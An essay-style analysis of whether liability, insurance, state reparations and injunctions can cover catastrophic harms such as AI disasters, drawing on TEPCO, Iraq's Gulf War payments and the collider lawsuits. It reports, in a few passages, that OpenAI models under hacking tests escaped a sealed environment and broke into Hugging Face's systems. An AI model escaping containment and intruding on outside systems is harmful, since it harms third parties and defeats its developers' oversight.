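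Developers can buy far less than $20 billion of cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that insurers are mostly pulling out of the market. OpenAI has reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which is 1.5% of Trout's figure. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Businesses that use AI also have trouble getting cover. More than 60 American insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and the specialist insurers that do cover AI offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

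Some developers have looked into captives, which are insurance companies that a firm owns and funds itself. Allen calls a captive "a balance sheet partition", which is roughly right for victims, because unless the captive passes part of the risk to outside reinsurers, it can pay them only with the developer's own money. That money can at least be set aside so that the developer cannot spend it on something else.

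Insurers stay away for two main reasons. They cannot put a limit on their losses, because thousands of businesses run the same few AI models and one defect could produce claims from all of them at once. They also cannot see how careful the customer is, and compulsory insurance depends on this in Shavell's model. Judging the customer's care has become harder as developers restrict access to their most dangerous models. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

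An AI accident has already harmed a company that had no contract with the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment when the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. They touched no customer data. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, and by early September OpenAI had not agreed. Insurers would have to price this kind of event with almost no past data. The episode does not show that developers are judgment-proof, because OpenAI could easily have afforded what Hugging Face asked for.

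Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for governments to make AI developers carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Allen takes the proposal seriously but doubts that the American nuclear scheme, the Price-Anderson Act, would transfer to AI. The Act covers about a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, and a reactor accident is a single local event. An AI model runs inside very many businesses in every sector, so it would be hard even to certify that a covered accident had happened. Insurers might also make poor regulators. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose study of cyber insurance Allen discusses, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow safety requirements and enforced them unevenly. More generous insurance would therefore help compensate victims before it did much to make developers more careful. Even a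 $20 billion ceiling would leave 98% of a $1,000 billion loss uncovered.

### What a trillion-dollar company is worth to its victims

Trout's figures are from mid-2025, and the companies have since become far richer. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, nearly thirty times the valuation Trout used. That is more than the $1 trillion of harm in the worked example, so the largest developers may seem to have outgrown the judgment-proof problem.

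The company's market value is what investors will pay for a share in its future profits, not money it holds. An AI disaster might end those profits by driving away customers or leading governments to shut the models down. TEPCO's shares lost about nine-tenths of their value in the three months after the tsunami. The company could try to raise cash by selling new shares, but buyers would be investing in a business that had just caused a catastrophe and owed most of its worth to the victims. The offering was for about $81 billion of shares. A fall in the share price would not reduce whatever cash the company received from it, but the company might already have spent that cash on computers and staff.

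Suppose a company worth $1,750 billion causes $1,000 billion of harm, and the disaster destroys nine-tenths of the company's value, as happened to TEPCO. The company would have $175 billion left. If the victims could seize all of it, they would get 17.5 cents for each dollar they had lost. A claimant abroad would have to collect even that through the courts, and would face the same obstacles as Missouri.

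The objection is stronger when applied to deterrence, because a very valuable company has good reason to be careful even if its victims will never be paid. The owners in this case lose everything. The collapse of the business costs them $1,575 billion, and the remaining $175 billion goes to the victims. Halving the risk from 1% to 0.5% is therefore worth $8.75 billion a year to the owners, and they should be willing to spend $1 billion on it, although only a tenth of that incentive comes from liability. Trout makes a similar point in criticising the simple judgment-proof model for ignoring the future profits a company would lose.

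But the owners lose the same $1,750 billion whether the harm is $2 trillion or $20 trillion, so their incentive to take care again stops growing once the harm exceeds the company's value. They must also believe that the danger is real, and they may fear a rival more. If a year's delay for safety seems likely to lose the company its place in the market, its managers must weigh that ruin against ruin from liability. They will probably give more weight to losing the market, because it would happen sooner and is more familiar.

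## When the payer is a state

Once a company's money runs out, a government is the obvious remaining payer. Japan stepped in for TEPCO, and a source state that had broken the no-harm rule would owe reparation in its own right. States are also much harder to bankrupt than companies because they can tax and borrow against tax revenue from decades ahead.

How much a state can pay this way depends on the size of its economy. A state with a yearly output of $4 trillion, roughly the size of Britain's, could borrow about $690 billion at 4% interest by committing 1% of that output, or $40 billion, every year for 30 years. Covering a loss of $3 trillion on the same terms would take about 4.3% of its output each year, well above what Britain spends on its armed forces. For the United States, with an output of about $30 trillion, the same debt would take roughly 0.6%. The American government ran a deficit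 of about $3.1 trillion in 2020 alone.

A few very rich states could pay for losses that would ruin any company, if they chose to and if the disaster left their economies intact. Most states could not pay that much. For example, Uganda's economic output in 2022 was around $45 billion, and 1% of that each year for 30 years would support less than $8 billion of borrowing.

### Does the law excuse a state that cannot pay?

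Crippling compensation is an award so large that paying it would ruin the responsible state or deprive its people of subsistence. The Chorzów standard of full reparation has no stated exception for such awards. The International Law Commission's 1996 draft articles provided that reparation must never deprive a state's population of its own means of subsistence, but the Commission dropped that provision from the final articles of 2001.

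In the 2001 commentary, the International Law Commission acknowledged the worry that full reparation could lead to "disproportionate and even crippling requirements". It answered that the law already contains enough limits. A state does not owe compensation for harm too remote from its wrongful act, and it need not restore what it took if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit.

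These limits remove inflated and speculative claims, but they depend on the harm and its cause, not on what the debtor can afford. If a state's wrongful act directly causes $3 trillion of well-documented damage, an award of $3 trillion is proportionate to the injury but may still be ruinous.

Mārtiņš Paparinskis, the international lawyer whose count of awards between states appeared earlier, argued for an exception in *A Case against Crippling Compensation in International Law of State Responsibility* (2020). He accepts that the 2001 articles permit crippling awards and that states have not seriously challenged this. He thinks the Commission's reasons for permitting them were weak at the time and are weaker now. The rule rested on the assumptions that ruinous claims would be rare, that other rules would stop the few that arose, and that governments would hold back from making them because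 each might be the debtor next time.

A foreign company that sues a government under an investment treaty has no such reason to hold back. In July 2019 an arbitration tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay a mining company about $5.8 billion over a refused licence, nearly as much as the $6 billion the International Monetary Fund had agreed to lend the country that month. The two sides later settled. According to *Crippling Compensation*, the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's account of a discussion there of Paparinskis's paper, the way such tribunals assess damages does not easily account for an award's effect on a state's capacity to deliver basic public goods.

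The case against an exception is that excusing the debtor leaves the loss with the victims, who may be poorer than the people the exception protects. The victims' government might have to cut its own public services to look after them. An exception could also favour a government that had wasted its wealth over one that had saved.

The dispute makes only a limited difference to the question of capacity. Victims of a very large disaster cannot collect their full claim if there is no exception, and an exception would reduce the claim itself. The main practical difference is that a state that cannot pay the full debt today may be able to pay it later if it recovers, a chance the victims lose if a court reduces the award. Iraq's payments for its invasion of Kuwait suggest that this chance can be worth having.

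### What states have paid

| Debtor and creditor | Claimed | Awarded | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq to claimants from the 1990–91 Gulf War | $352.5 billion | $52.4 billion | All of it, by January 2022 |
| Eritrea to Ethiopia | Billions of dollars | $174.0 million | No known payment |
| Ethiopia to Eritrea | Billions of dollars | $163.5 million | No known payment |
| Uganda to the Democratic Republic of the Congo | More than $11 billion | $325 million | In yearly instalments of $65 million from September 2022 |

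Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council declared it liable for all direct loss from the invasion and set up the UN Compensation Commission to assess claims and pay them from a fund. People, companies and governments filed about 2.7 million claims for a total of $352.5 billion, and the Commission awarded $52.4 billion. Panels rejected or reduced many claims for lack of proof or because the loss was too indirect, so the difference is weak evidence of what Iraq could afford. Successful claimants eventually received the full principal, without interest.

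Iraq paid because the Security Council controlled its oil revenue. Sanctions barred Iraq from selling oil freely, and in 1991 its government refused the Council's terms for selling some. For the next five years the compensation fund received very little. Iraq then accepted the oil-for-food programme, under which buyers paid into an account run by the United Nations. Thirty per cent of the proceeds went to the fund before Iraq could use any of the money. The Council cut this share to 25% in 2000 and, after the American-led invasion of 2003, to 5%.

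The falling percentage is evidence that Iraq's ability to pay mattered even in this case. When the Security Council created the fund in 1991, it asked for the level of payments to reflect the needs of Iraq's people and economy. It therefore kept the debt the same but changed how fast it was collected. Payments stopped from 2014 to 2018, while Iraq was fighting Islamic State. Iraq, a major oil exporter under binding UN orders, took about three decades to pay $52.4 billion.

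Collecting this way from a stronger state would be hard because the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a Security Council resolution, and the states most able to pay are among them. The veto is a contingent obstacle, in the sense used earlier, because states could agree to a different collection system. Iraq is better evidence of what collection requires than of the most that any state could pay.

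Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a border war from 1998 to 2000 and then agreed to let a claims commission in The Hague decide what each owed the other. Both were among the poorest countries in the world, and each asked for sums that the other could hardly have raised. In its final awards of August 2009, the commission recognised that large awards might exceed a state's capacity to pay or seriously injure its people. It considered whether to cap them, but the amounts it awarded were low enough that it did not have to decide. After the two sides' awards were offset, Eritrea owed about $10.5 million.

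Even that small balance appears to have gone unpaid. Lack of money cannot fully explain this, given how small the debt was, and the two governments remained enemies until 2018. Nobody controlled either state's revenue as the Security Council had controlled Iraq's.

Uganda invaded the Democratic Republic of the Congo and occupied its Ituri region between 1998 and 2003. The International Court of Justice found Uganda responsible in 2005, but the two states failed to agree on a sum. In February 2022 the court awarded $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property damage and $60 million for looted natural resources. Uganda paid the first instalment on time. Any late instalment would carry 6% interest.

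Most of the reduction from $11 billion was due to problems with evidence and causation. Congo had claimed for 180,000 civilian deaths across the whole conflict, but the court found that Uganda owed reparation for between 10,000 and 15,000. About half the total claim was for damage to the Congolese economy as a whole. The court awarded nothing for this because Congo had not shown a sufficiently direct link to Uganda's conduct. Paparinskis notes that the court also left open whether international law covers macroeconomic damage at all. A disaster costing trillions would probably do much of its harm this way, through lost output and employment, so its victims could lose a large part of their claim before the debtor's ability to pay became an issue.

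The court was satisfied that Uganda could afford $325 million over five years, so it declined to decide whether a state's economic condition should reduce what it owes. The Eritrea–Ethiopia commission had also declined to decide this. Judges could avoid the question in both cases because the awards were low, but they would have to answer it if the proven loss were several trillion dollars.

### The International Law Commission returns to the question

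The International Law Commission took up compensation again in 2025, on the basis of a syllabus that Paparinskis had written the year before. It made him special rapporteur, the member who prepares its work on a topic. His first report, dated 10 March 2026, proposed a safeguard against crippling compensation. The Commission debated the report from 7 to 14 July.

Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, welcomed the safeguard in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*. He asked the Commission to examine it in light of investment arbitration, where the prospect of a huge award may discourage a government from passing legitimate laws, an effect known as regulatory chill. He also wondered whether a state's public purpose, such as protecting human rights or the environment, should affect what it owes.

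That worry is reasonable for investment claims but fits transboundary disasters poorly. A government that hesitates to regulate a mine for fear of a lawsuit may harm its people, whereas liability is meant to make a government hesitate to license a dangerous plant for fear of what it might owe its neighbours. Oyarzábal argued more generally that the rules on compensation should depend on which obligation the state has broken, and the safeguard seems a good candidate for a rule that varies in this way.

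The safeguard is still some way from becoming law. According to the International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* summary, the Commission discussed the report and asked the UN Secretariat for a memorandum, due for the session after next. On 26 October 2026, governments began debating the Commission's work in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee.

The project is also limited in scope, because Paparinskis's syllabus excludes compensation for harm from lawful activities, as well as enforcement. Even a complete set of rules would therefore not settle what a careful source state owes after an accident, or how to make a careless one pay.

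Russia's war against Ukraine may test these ideas sooner than any accident. The Register of Damage for Ukraine (2026), which records losses for a future claims commission, had received more than 170,000 claims by 17 July. In February 2025 the World Bank and its partners estimated that rebuilding Ukraine would cost $524 billion over ten years, ten times what Iraq paid. Lithuania welcomed the Commission's project but insisted that only the responsible state should bear the cost of the awards. A safeguard for Russia's population would leave part of that cost with Ukrainians or with governments that support them. Western governments have frozen around $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, so part of the money is already outside Russia's control. Frozen assets like these would not normally be available after an industrial disaster.

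### A loss of several trillion dollars

Iraq paid $52.4 billion, the most an international claims body has obtained from a state. Germany has paid more to victims of Nazi persecution, over €80 billion, but mostly under its own laws and over about seventy years. Iraq's total would cover 1.7% of a $3 trillion loss, and paying the rest at Iraq's average pace would take more than 1,700 years.

Past payments are an imperfect guide to capacity, since nobody has tried to collect $3 trillion from a rich state. But interest would make such a debt even harder to pay. Oyarzábal describes a claim against Costa Rica over expropriated land worth $4.15 million. The award, 22 years later, was about $16 million, most of it interest. At 4%, a debt of $3 trillion adds $120 billion in its first year, more than twice everything Iraq paid. A state paying $40 billion a year, as in the earlier example, would never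 reduce what it owed. Creditors would have to waive interest, as they in effect did for Iraq, and the debt would still take 75 years to clear.

One could object that this standard is too high, since partial payment is still reparation. Canada settled the Cosmos 954 claim for about half of what it had asked, and few people would call that a failure of liability. Money can also go first to those who need it most. The UN Compensation Commission gave priority to individuals who had fled, been injured or lost family members, often paying them fixed sums of a few thousand dollars, while companies and governments waited. A fund with $690 billion after a $3 trillion disaster could do a great deal of good this way.

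The objection is right about repair, because most of what real victims receive is partial compensation. Partial payment does less for deterrence. A state that can pay at most $690 billion has the same financial reason to prevent a $3 trillion disaster as a $690 billion disaster, just as Shavell's judgment-proof company disregards harm beyond its assets. The incentive may be even weaker for a government, because the ministers who license a dangerous activity do not pay the bill themselves and may have left office long before it is due.

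When a state pays compensation, the cost falls on citizens who may have had no say in the decision that led to the harm, and on people not yet born when it was made. Some of them will be poorer than the foreigners they are compensating.

If a state can pay part of the loss, premise 2 and the case for paying in advance apply only to the rest. In the $4 trillion economy, liability could cover $690 billion of the $3 trillion loss, leaving about $2.3 trillion uncovered. If the disaster had a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, ex ante compensation for the uncovered part would be about $2.3 billion a year, rather than $3 billion for the whole loss. The United States could in principle pay the full $3 trillion afterwards if the disaster left it able to tax and borrow, so inability to pay would not be a reason for it to pay in advance for a disaster of this size.

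## When no court, claimant or payer survives

Even when the payer is a rich state, liability can compensate people for a disaster only if the claimants and the payer survive, the courts still work, and there is enough left to buy for money to be useful. The largest catastrophes could remove any of these conditions, and human extinction would remove all four. A war or the collapse of a government usually removes one or two, so part of the liability may survive.

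| Loss | Repair | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| The claimants die | Impossible for the dead, though relatives can recover their own losses | Survives if someone else, such as the state, can collect the full sum |
| The payer ceases to exist | Depends on whether a successor takes over the debt | Limited to what the payer itself stood to lose |
| The courts stop working | Waits until someone rebuilds them | Weaker, because payment comes late or never |
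| Money becomes useless | Impossible until people can produce goods again | None from a debt due afterwards, although a charge due beforehand still has an effect |

### What damages for a death pay for

Compensation makes an injured person better off than they would be without it, but it cannot do this once the person is dead. A payment can still serve something they cared about, for example by supporting their children, but only if the children are alive to receive it.

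American law is similar. The law professor Eric Johnson (2009) explains in *The Black Hole Case* that relatives can claim for their own losses, and the estate can claim for pain the victim suffered before dying. Nobody can claim for the death itself, so someone who instantly kills a person with no family or loved ones will generally owe nothing.

A disaster that leaves fewer surviving relatives can cost the injurer less per victim. If an explosion kills one parent, the other parent and the children can claim for lost income and companionship, but most of those claims disappear if it kills the whole family.

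A legislature could preserve the deterrent by making the injurer pay the treasury the full value of every life lost. Johnson cites a figure of about $5 million a life, which economists derive from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. The charge would not compensate the dead, but it would give the injurer the right incentive to take care, as long as a treasury survived to collect it.

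### Debts and courts that came back

A debt can outlive the state that owed it. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it owed foreign lenders roughly $70 billion. Russia took over nearly all of this debt in exchange for Soviet assets abroad, and made the last payment, $125 million to Bosnia and Herzegovina, in 2017. The Bolsheviks, by contrast, repudiated the tsars' debts in 1918, and French bondholders waited until 1996 for a $400 million settlement, a small fraction of what they had lost. Russia made both arrangements in the 1990s, when it needed foreign credit.

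These were loans for agreed amounts. The law is less settled on whether a new state inherits the duty to repair its predecessor's wrongs. Even if Russia had inherited such a duty for Chernobyl, it could not have paid for losses on the scale of Belarus's, so the size of the claim would have been a bigger problem than the end of the Soviet Union.

Courts can also return. The Allied armies closed Germany's courts in 1945 and began reopening them within months. Rwanda lost most of its judges in the genocide of 1994, and community courts later heard more than a million cases. But most Rwandan survivors who won damages never collected them, largely because the people who owed the money were poor. Delay also weakens deterrence. At an interest rate of 4%, a $10 billion debt that nobody can enforce for 30 years costs the injurer about $3.1 billion in today's money, unless the courts later add interest.

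In 1923, hyperinflation in Germany let borrowers pay off mortgages with nearly worthless marks. The country's highest court stopped this that November, and a 1925 statute restored mortgages to a quarter of their value in gold. Lenders recovered something because the houses, farms and factories were still there. A new currency would not help people whose farms and factories had stopped producing.

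In each of these cases enough people survived to govern, judge and work, often with help from countries that the disaster had not reached. Extinction would leave nobody to do these things and no country to help. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay on AI liability, Gabriel Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction or over a lesser catastrophe that stopped the legal system from working.

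Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that governments usually have a financial reason to collect money in advance from dangerous industries, because they end up paying for the disasters. He adds that this reason does not apply to existential risks, since governments are judgment-proof against those as well. A finance ministry may save money by helping to prevent a $500 billion accident, but it would save nothing by helping to prevent extinction, because no government would be left to pay.

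### Is fear of death enough?

The prospect of dying along with everyone else deters an injurer only in proportion to what they personally would lose, so it cannot fully replace the threat of damages. That personal loss limits deterrence just as a company's assets do in Shavell's judgment-proof model.

Suppose the head of a company values their own survival at $1 billion, 200 times the $5 million per life that Johnson cites. A project with a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone has an expected personal cost of $1 million, so a selfish person would go ahead if they stood to gain more than that. At $5 million per life, the expected cost to the world's eight billion people is $40 trillion.

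Fear of death keeps most people from taking very large risks, since few would accept an even chance of dying, whatever the reward. It deters them much less from small risks, which people take every day for modest rewards. Someone who expects a rival to take the same risk anyway also gains little safety by holding back.

Johnson similarly questions whether physicists would tolerate a higher risk than other people, even though nobody suspects them of wanting to endanger the Earth. His example is particle colliders, which smash subatomic particles together. Their defenders used to ask how scientists who loved their children could endanger the planet. Before a collider on Long Island started up, four physicists calculated that on one set of assumptions the chance of destroying the planet was below one in 5,000, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist,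 criticised their reasoning, they lowered the figure to one in 50,000 and stopped judging what risk was acceptable. Both figures were upper limits, so the episode is weaker evidence of recklessness than Johnson claims. But it does suggest that fear for their own lives had not made the physicists especially demanding about safety.

But career incentives discourage physicists from warning of disaster. Johnson observes that a physicist who gives a false warning becomes a laughing stock, while one who wrongly keeps quiet would not be embarrassed for long, because no one would survive.

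### Going to court before the harm

An injunction is a court order to stop or not start an activity. It avoids all four losses because it does not depend on the injurer's wealth or on anyone surviving a disaster. If courts could reliably stop the worst risks, premise 4 would be much weaker, because forbidding a risk would be an alternative to paying for it in advance.

Several people sued over the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN, the European physics laboratory, operates under the French–Swiss border. They feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes that would grow inside the Earth and consume it instead of evaporating. Every suit failed, and no court held a trial on the physics.

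A Swiss court dismissed one suit against the Large Hadron Collider because CERN has immunity there by treaty. The European Court of Human Rights refused an urgent request to halt the collider, in a brief email that gave no reasons. A claimant in Germany wanted the government to use its membership of CERN to prevent operation at full power. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected that complaint in early 2010 because the claimant had not given a coherent account of how the collider would cause a disaster.

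The best-known case began in Hawaii in March 2008, when Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy and others. According to the order in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008), they alleged that the collider could set off irreversible processes leading to the destruction of the Earth. Their legal claim was only that the United States, having helped to fund the project, first had to write an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September because American involvement was too slight for the statute to apply. She accepted that scientists disagreed about the collider, but suggested that the matter should be settled through politics. Even a victory would only have paused the project while officials wrote the statement.

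Wagner appealed and lost. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (Ninth Circuit, 2010), the appeals court held that he had no standing, meaning no right to bring the claim, because a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. The judges also found that the United States was only an observer at CERN and did not control it. The destruction of the Earth would therefore be "in no way attributable" to the missing statement, according to the ruling as quoted in the news report *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*.

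Most of these obstacles could be removed or avoided. States gave CERN its immunity and could limit it. Johnson argues that CERN has no immunity in American courts and does enough of its computing in Illinois for someone to sue it there directly. Standing is the more serious problem. If courts treated every harm as speculative until part of it had happened, they could never stop an extinction that came without warning. The Ninth Circuit, however, required only "some credible threat of harm", which a plaintiff with better evidence might be able to show.

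American courts have occasionally stopped an activity because of a small risk to life. During the Second World War, a railway in Kentucky asked for an order against a coal mine whose tunnelling could cause a landslide onto the railway's trains. The trial judge refused because a landslide at the wrong moment was improbable. In 1946 the appeals court reversed, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

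### How to weigh a tiny chance of losing everything

Johnson wanted a court to decide the collider case on its merits. Under one American test for a temporary injunction, the plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardship tips sharply in their favour. Losing the planet is plainly worse than delaying an experiment, so the court would have to decide whether the danger raises a serious question. A judge cannot check the physics, and most of the experts who could check it have careers that depend on the answer.

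The usual way to calculate an expected loss is to multiply its probability by its size. If the loss of humanity counts as infinite, a probability of zero makes the expected loss zero, while one in a trillion makes it infinite. CERN's main safety study found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which could mean either probability.

Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, used finite numbers in his cost-benefit analysis of the Long Island collider. He assumed benefits of $2.1 billion, costs of $1.7 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction over ten years. Johnson tried other values for the loss from extinction, and the table shows Posner's calculation with each of them.

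| Value of the loss | Expected loss | Net benefit of the collider |
|---|---|---|
| $500 trillion (Posner) | $0.5 billion | –$0.1 billion |
| $180 trillion, with benefits raised to $3.0 billion | $0.18 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $30 quadrillion, or $5 million for each of six billion people | $30 billion | –$29.6 billion |
| $3.87 septillion, counting everyone who might live in the next five billion years | $3.87 quintillion | –$3.87 quintillion |
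| Nothing, since American law pays nothing for a sudden death without survivors | $0 | $0.4 billion |

Johnson's conclusion that such calculations shed little light on the case seems too pessimistic. With Posner's costs and benefits and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the collider is worth running only if a human life is worth less than about $67,000, far below the $5 million that Johnson cites. That risk is therefore too high to justify the experiment. The calculation cannot establish, however, whether the chance really is one in a million.

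Johnson's proposal is that judges should examine the people and the reasoning behind the probability. They would ask how new the theory is, how easily its authors could have made a mistake, whether the group discourages dissent, and who gains from a finding of safety. He draws on a formula by the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg:

P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|¬A) · P(¬A)

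Here X is the disaster, A means that the safety argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed. Suppose experts put the risk at one in a billion, but their argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The total risk is then about one in a million. That is a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that their argument is flawed.

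CERN did poorly by these standards. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) also recounts. By 2001 theorists had shown that CERN's new collider might. The next assurance was that any black holes would evaporate, but a leading theorist questioned this in 2004. By 2008 the safety argument rested partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars, five of them from a single paper. Everyone who wrote the two main safety papers that year had ties to CERN.

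But the chance that a safety argument is flawed differs from the chance that the world will end. The formula also requires P(X|¬A), the risk if the experts are wrong, and a judge will not find it by studying a laboratory's culture. Ambition and group loyalty are also common in large research projects, so the test could stop many harmless ones. Johnson acknowledges that objectors might manipulate courts into halting any science too complicated for a layperson, and he takes no position on whether the collider should run. It has run since 2009 without visible harm, which is some evidence for the physicists, although he had pointed out that a slow-growing black hole would give no early sign.

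### The suit to stop advanced AI

On 12 November 2026 four American non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to block further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the request as a ban on developing or deploying new models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) adds that it would stop AI systems from independently researching more capable AI.

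The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the health or comfort of the community.

Their position is stronger than Sancho and Wagner's, partly because the defendants are private companies without CERN's immunity and some harm has already happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the attack on Hugging Face in July, which it says OpenAI discovered only days later. The defendants have also given warnings themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, whereas CERN's physicists denied that there was any danger. The groups also cite a document from Anthropic's share offering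 that comes close to premise 2. In it, the company, which is one of those that would have to pay, acknowledges that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The hacking incidents show that developers can lose control of their models, but not how likely the next model is to kill everyone. A judge might also follow Gillmor and leave the question to politicians. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court eased that requirement in 2023, when it held that an organisation can count resources it diverts to fighting the practice as such a loss.

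A Californian order would bind only these defendants. Developers in China or elsewhere could carry on, so an injunction might delay the danger without removing it. Courts in a developer's own country can protect people abroad, but if those courts refuse to act, people abroad have no similar way to reach the developer.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling and no response filed by any defendant as of 13 November. Suits by state governments may get further, because the Californian law does not require public prosecutors to show a loss of their own. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Claims Journal reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without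 outside oversight, and that the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

Courts can also let an injurer pay for harm instead of stopping it. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court allowed a cement plant near Albany to go on shaking its neighbours' homes and covering them with dust, provided it first paid for the permanent damage. The payment compensated the neighbours in advance for future harm, but that harm was certain and the neighbours were few. A court could hardly set such a payment for eight billion people facing a risk of extinction, even if money could make that risk acceptable.

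An injunction is the better remedy for a risk that nobody should run, because it leaves no danger to compensate people for. If a judge refuses an injunction because the risk is small or the benefits are large, the people exposed still face the danger and receive nothing for it. Premise 4 therefore still applies to risks that courts allow.

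## Harm that falls on every state at once

A disaster can hit every country and still leave courts, claimants and governments in place. A pandemic can do this, and so could a cyberattack on software that banks everywhere use. In Premise 2, universality is a single, separate reason for liability to fail, but it covers three different problems. First, no insurer or government outside the disaster is left to share the cost. Second, the state that caused the harm is also one of its victims. Third, the law on claims developed around disputes between two states, so it is unclear who may claim when every state has suffered.

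### Pooling losses that arrive together

Insurance works because the members of a pool seldom all suffer losses in the same year. Suppose n states share their losses equally. Each state's yearly loss has the same standard deviation, s, which is roughly how far the loss typically is from its average, so its variance is s². The correlation between any two states' losses is r, which is 0 if one state's loss gives no information about another's and 1 if all the losses rise and fall exactly together.

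The variance of the total loss is the sum of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss, which is what each member pays:

s² [r + (1 − r)/n]

Only the second term shrinks as the pool grows, so adding members cannot bring the variance below rs². The table shows the results for 190 states, about the number that exist, with s set at $100 billion.

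| Correlation (r) | Variance of the average loss | Standard deviation of each member's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 s² | $7.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.503 s² | $70.9 billion |
| 1 | s² | $100 billion |

If states' losses are uncorrelated, pooling them across all 190 states removes about 93% of the uncertainty. At a correlation of 0.5, a pool of ten states reduces the uncertainty to $74 billion, and adding the other 180 reduces it by only another $3 billion. At a correlation of 1, pooling does not reduce the uncertainty at all.

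The formula unrealistically treats the United States and Tuvalu as equally exposed. A fund can also be far too small even when the average correlation between states is low. Suppose each of 190 states has a 1% chance a year of a separate $100 billion accident, and a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a common event that costs every state $100 billion. The correlation between any two states is then only about 0.01. A $1 trillion fund would look ample, because about two states would claim in a normal year. After the common event, all 190 would claim a total of $19 trillion, and the fund could pay only about 5% of it.

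Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, spread losses across continents. In the mid-2020s their combined capital was around $700 billion, which also had to cover claims from every hurricane and earthquake they insured against. In 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published a scenario in which a cyberattack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, about five times that capital. Insurers would not owe most of this, because most of the victims would not be insured against it. Tran also argues that insurers cope well when they can identify the victims and measure the loss, but that climate change and other collective, gradual risks exceed what insurers and reinsurers can absorb.

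A universal disaster also reduces the value of the pool's savings. Insurers keep their reserves in bonds, shares and property, which are claims on what people will produce or pay in future. If production falls everywhere, those claims are worth less in total, and their owners all try to sell at once. In March 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy, foreign holders sold about $300 billion of US government bonds, normally the safest reserves. The market recovered only after the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, began buying on a huge scale. Stockpiles of grain or medicine would keep their usefulness better than bonds, but few pools hold any.

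Correlation is a much bigger structural problem for insurance than for liability. Insurance spreads a loss over people who did not cause it, while liability puts the loss on whoever did, which can work however closely losses are correlated. Suppose an accident costs every state 0.1% of its yearly output. Pooling would be useless, but the rest of the world would lose about $110 billion in total, and a source state with a yearly output of $4 trillion could borrow several times that. Even the Lloyd's scenario would cost well under 1% of world output over its five years.

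### When the source state is also a victim

Suppose three states, A, B and C, each produce 100 a year until a disaster cuts their output by 20%, 30% and 60% respectively. Their combined output falls from 300 to 190. Any one of them might have been the source, so the table shows what each would owe the other two if it were.

| State | Output lost | Output left | Owed to the others if it was the source | Shortfall |
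|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

None of them could pay in full from a year's output, even by leaving its own people with nothing. In this example, the source starts with 100 and the total damage is 110. The source's own loss reduces what it has left and what it owes others by the same amount, so the shortfall is 10 in every case. In general, a source state can pay in full only if the total damage, including its own, is no greater than the resources it had before the disaster.

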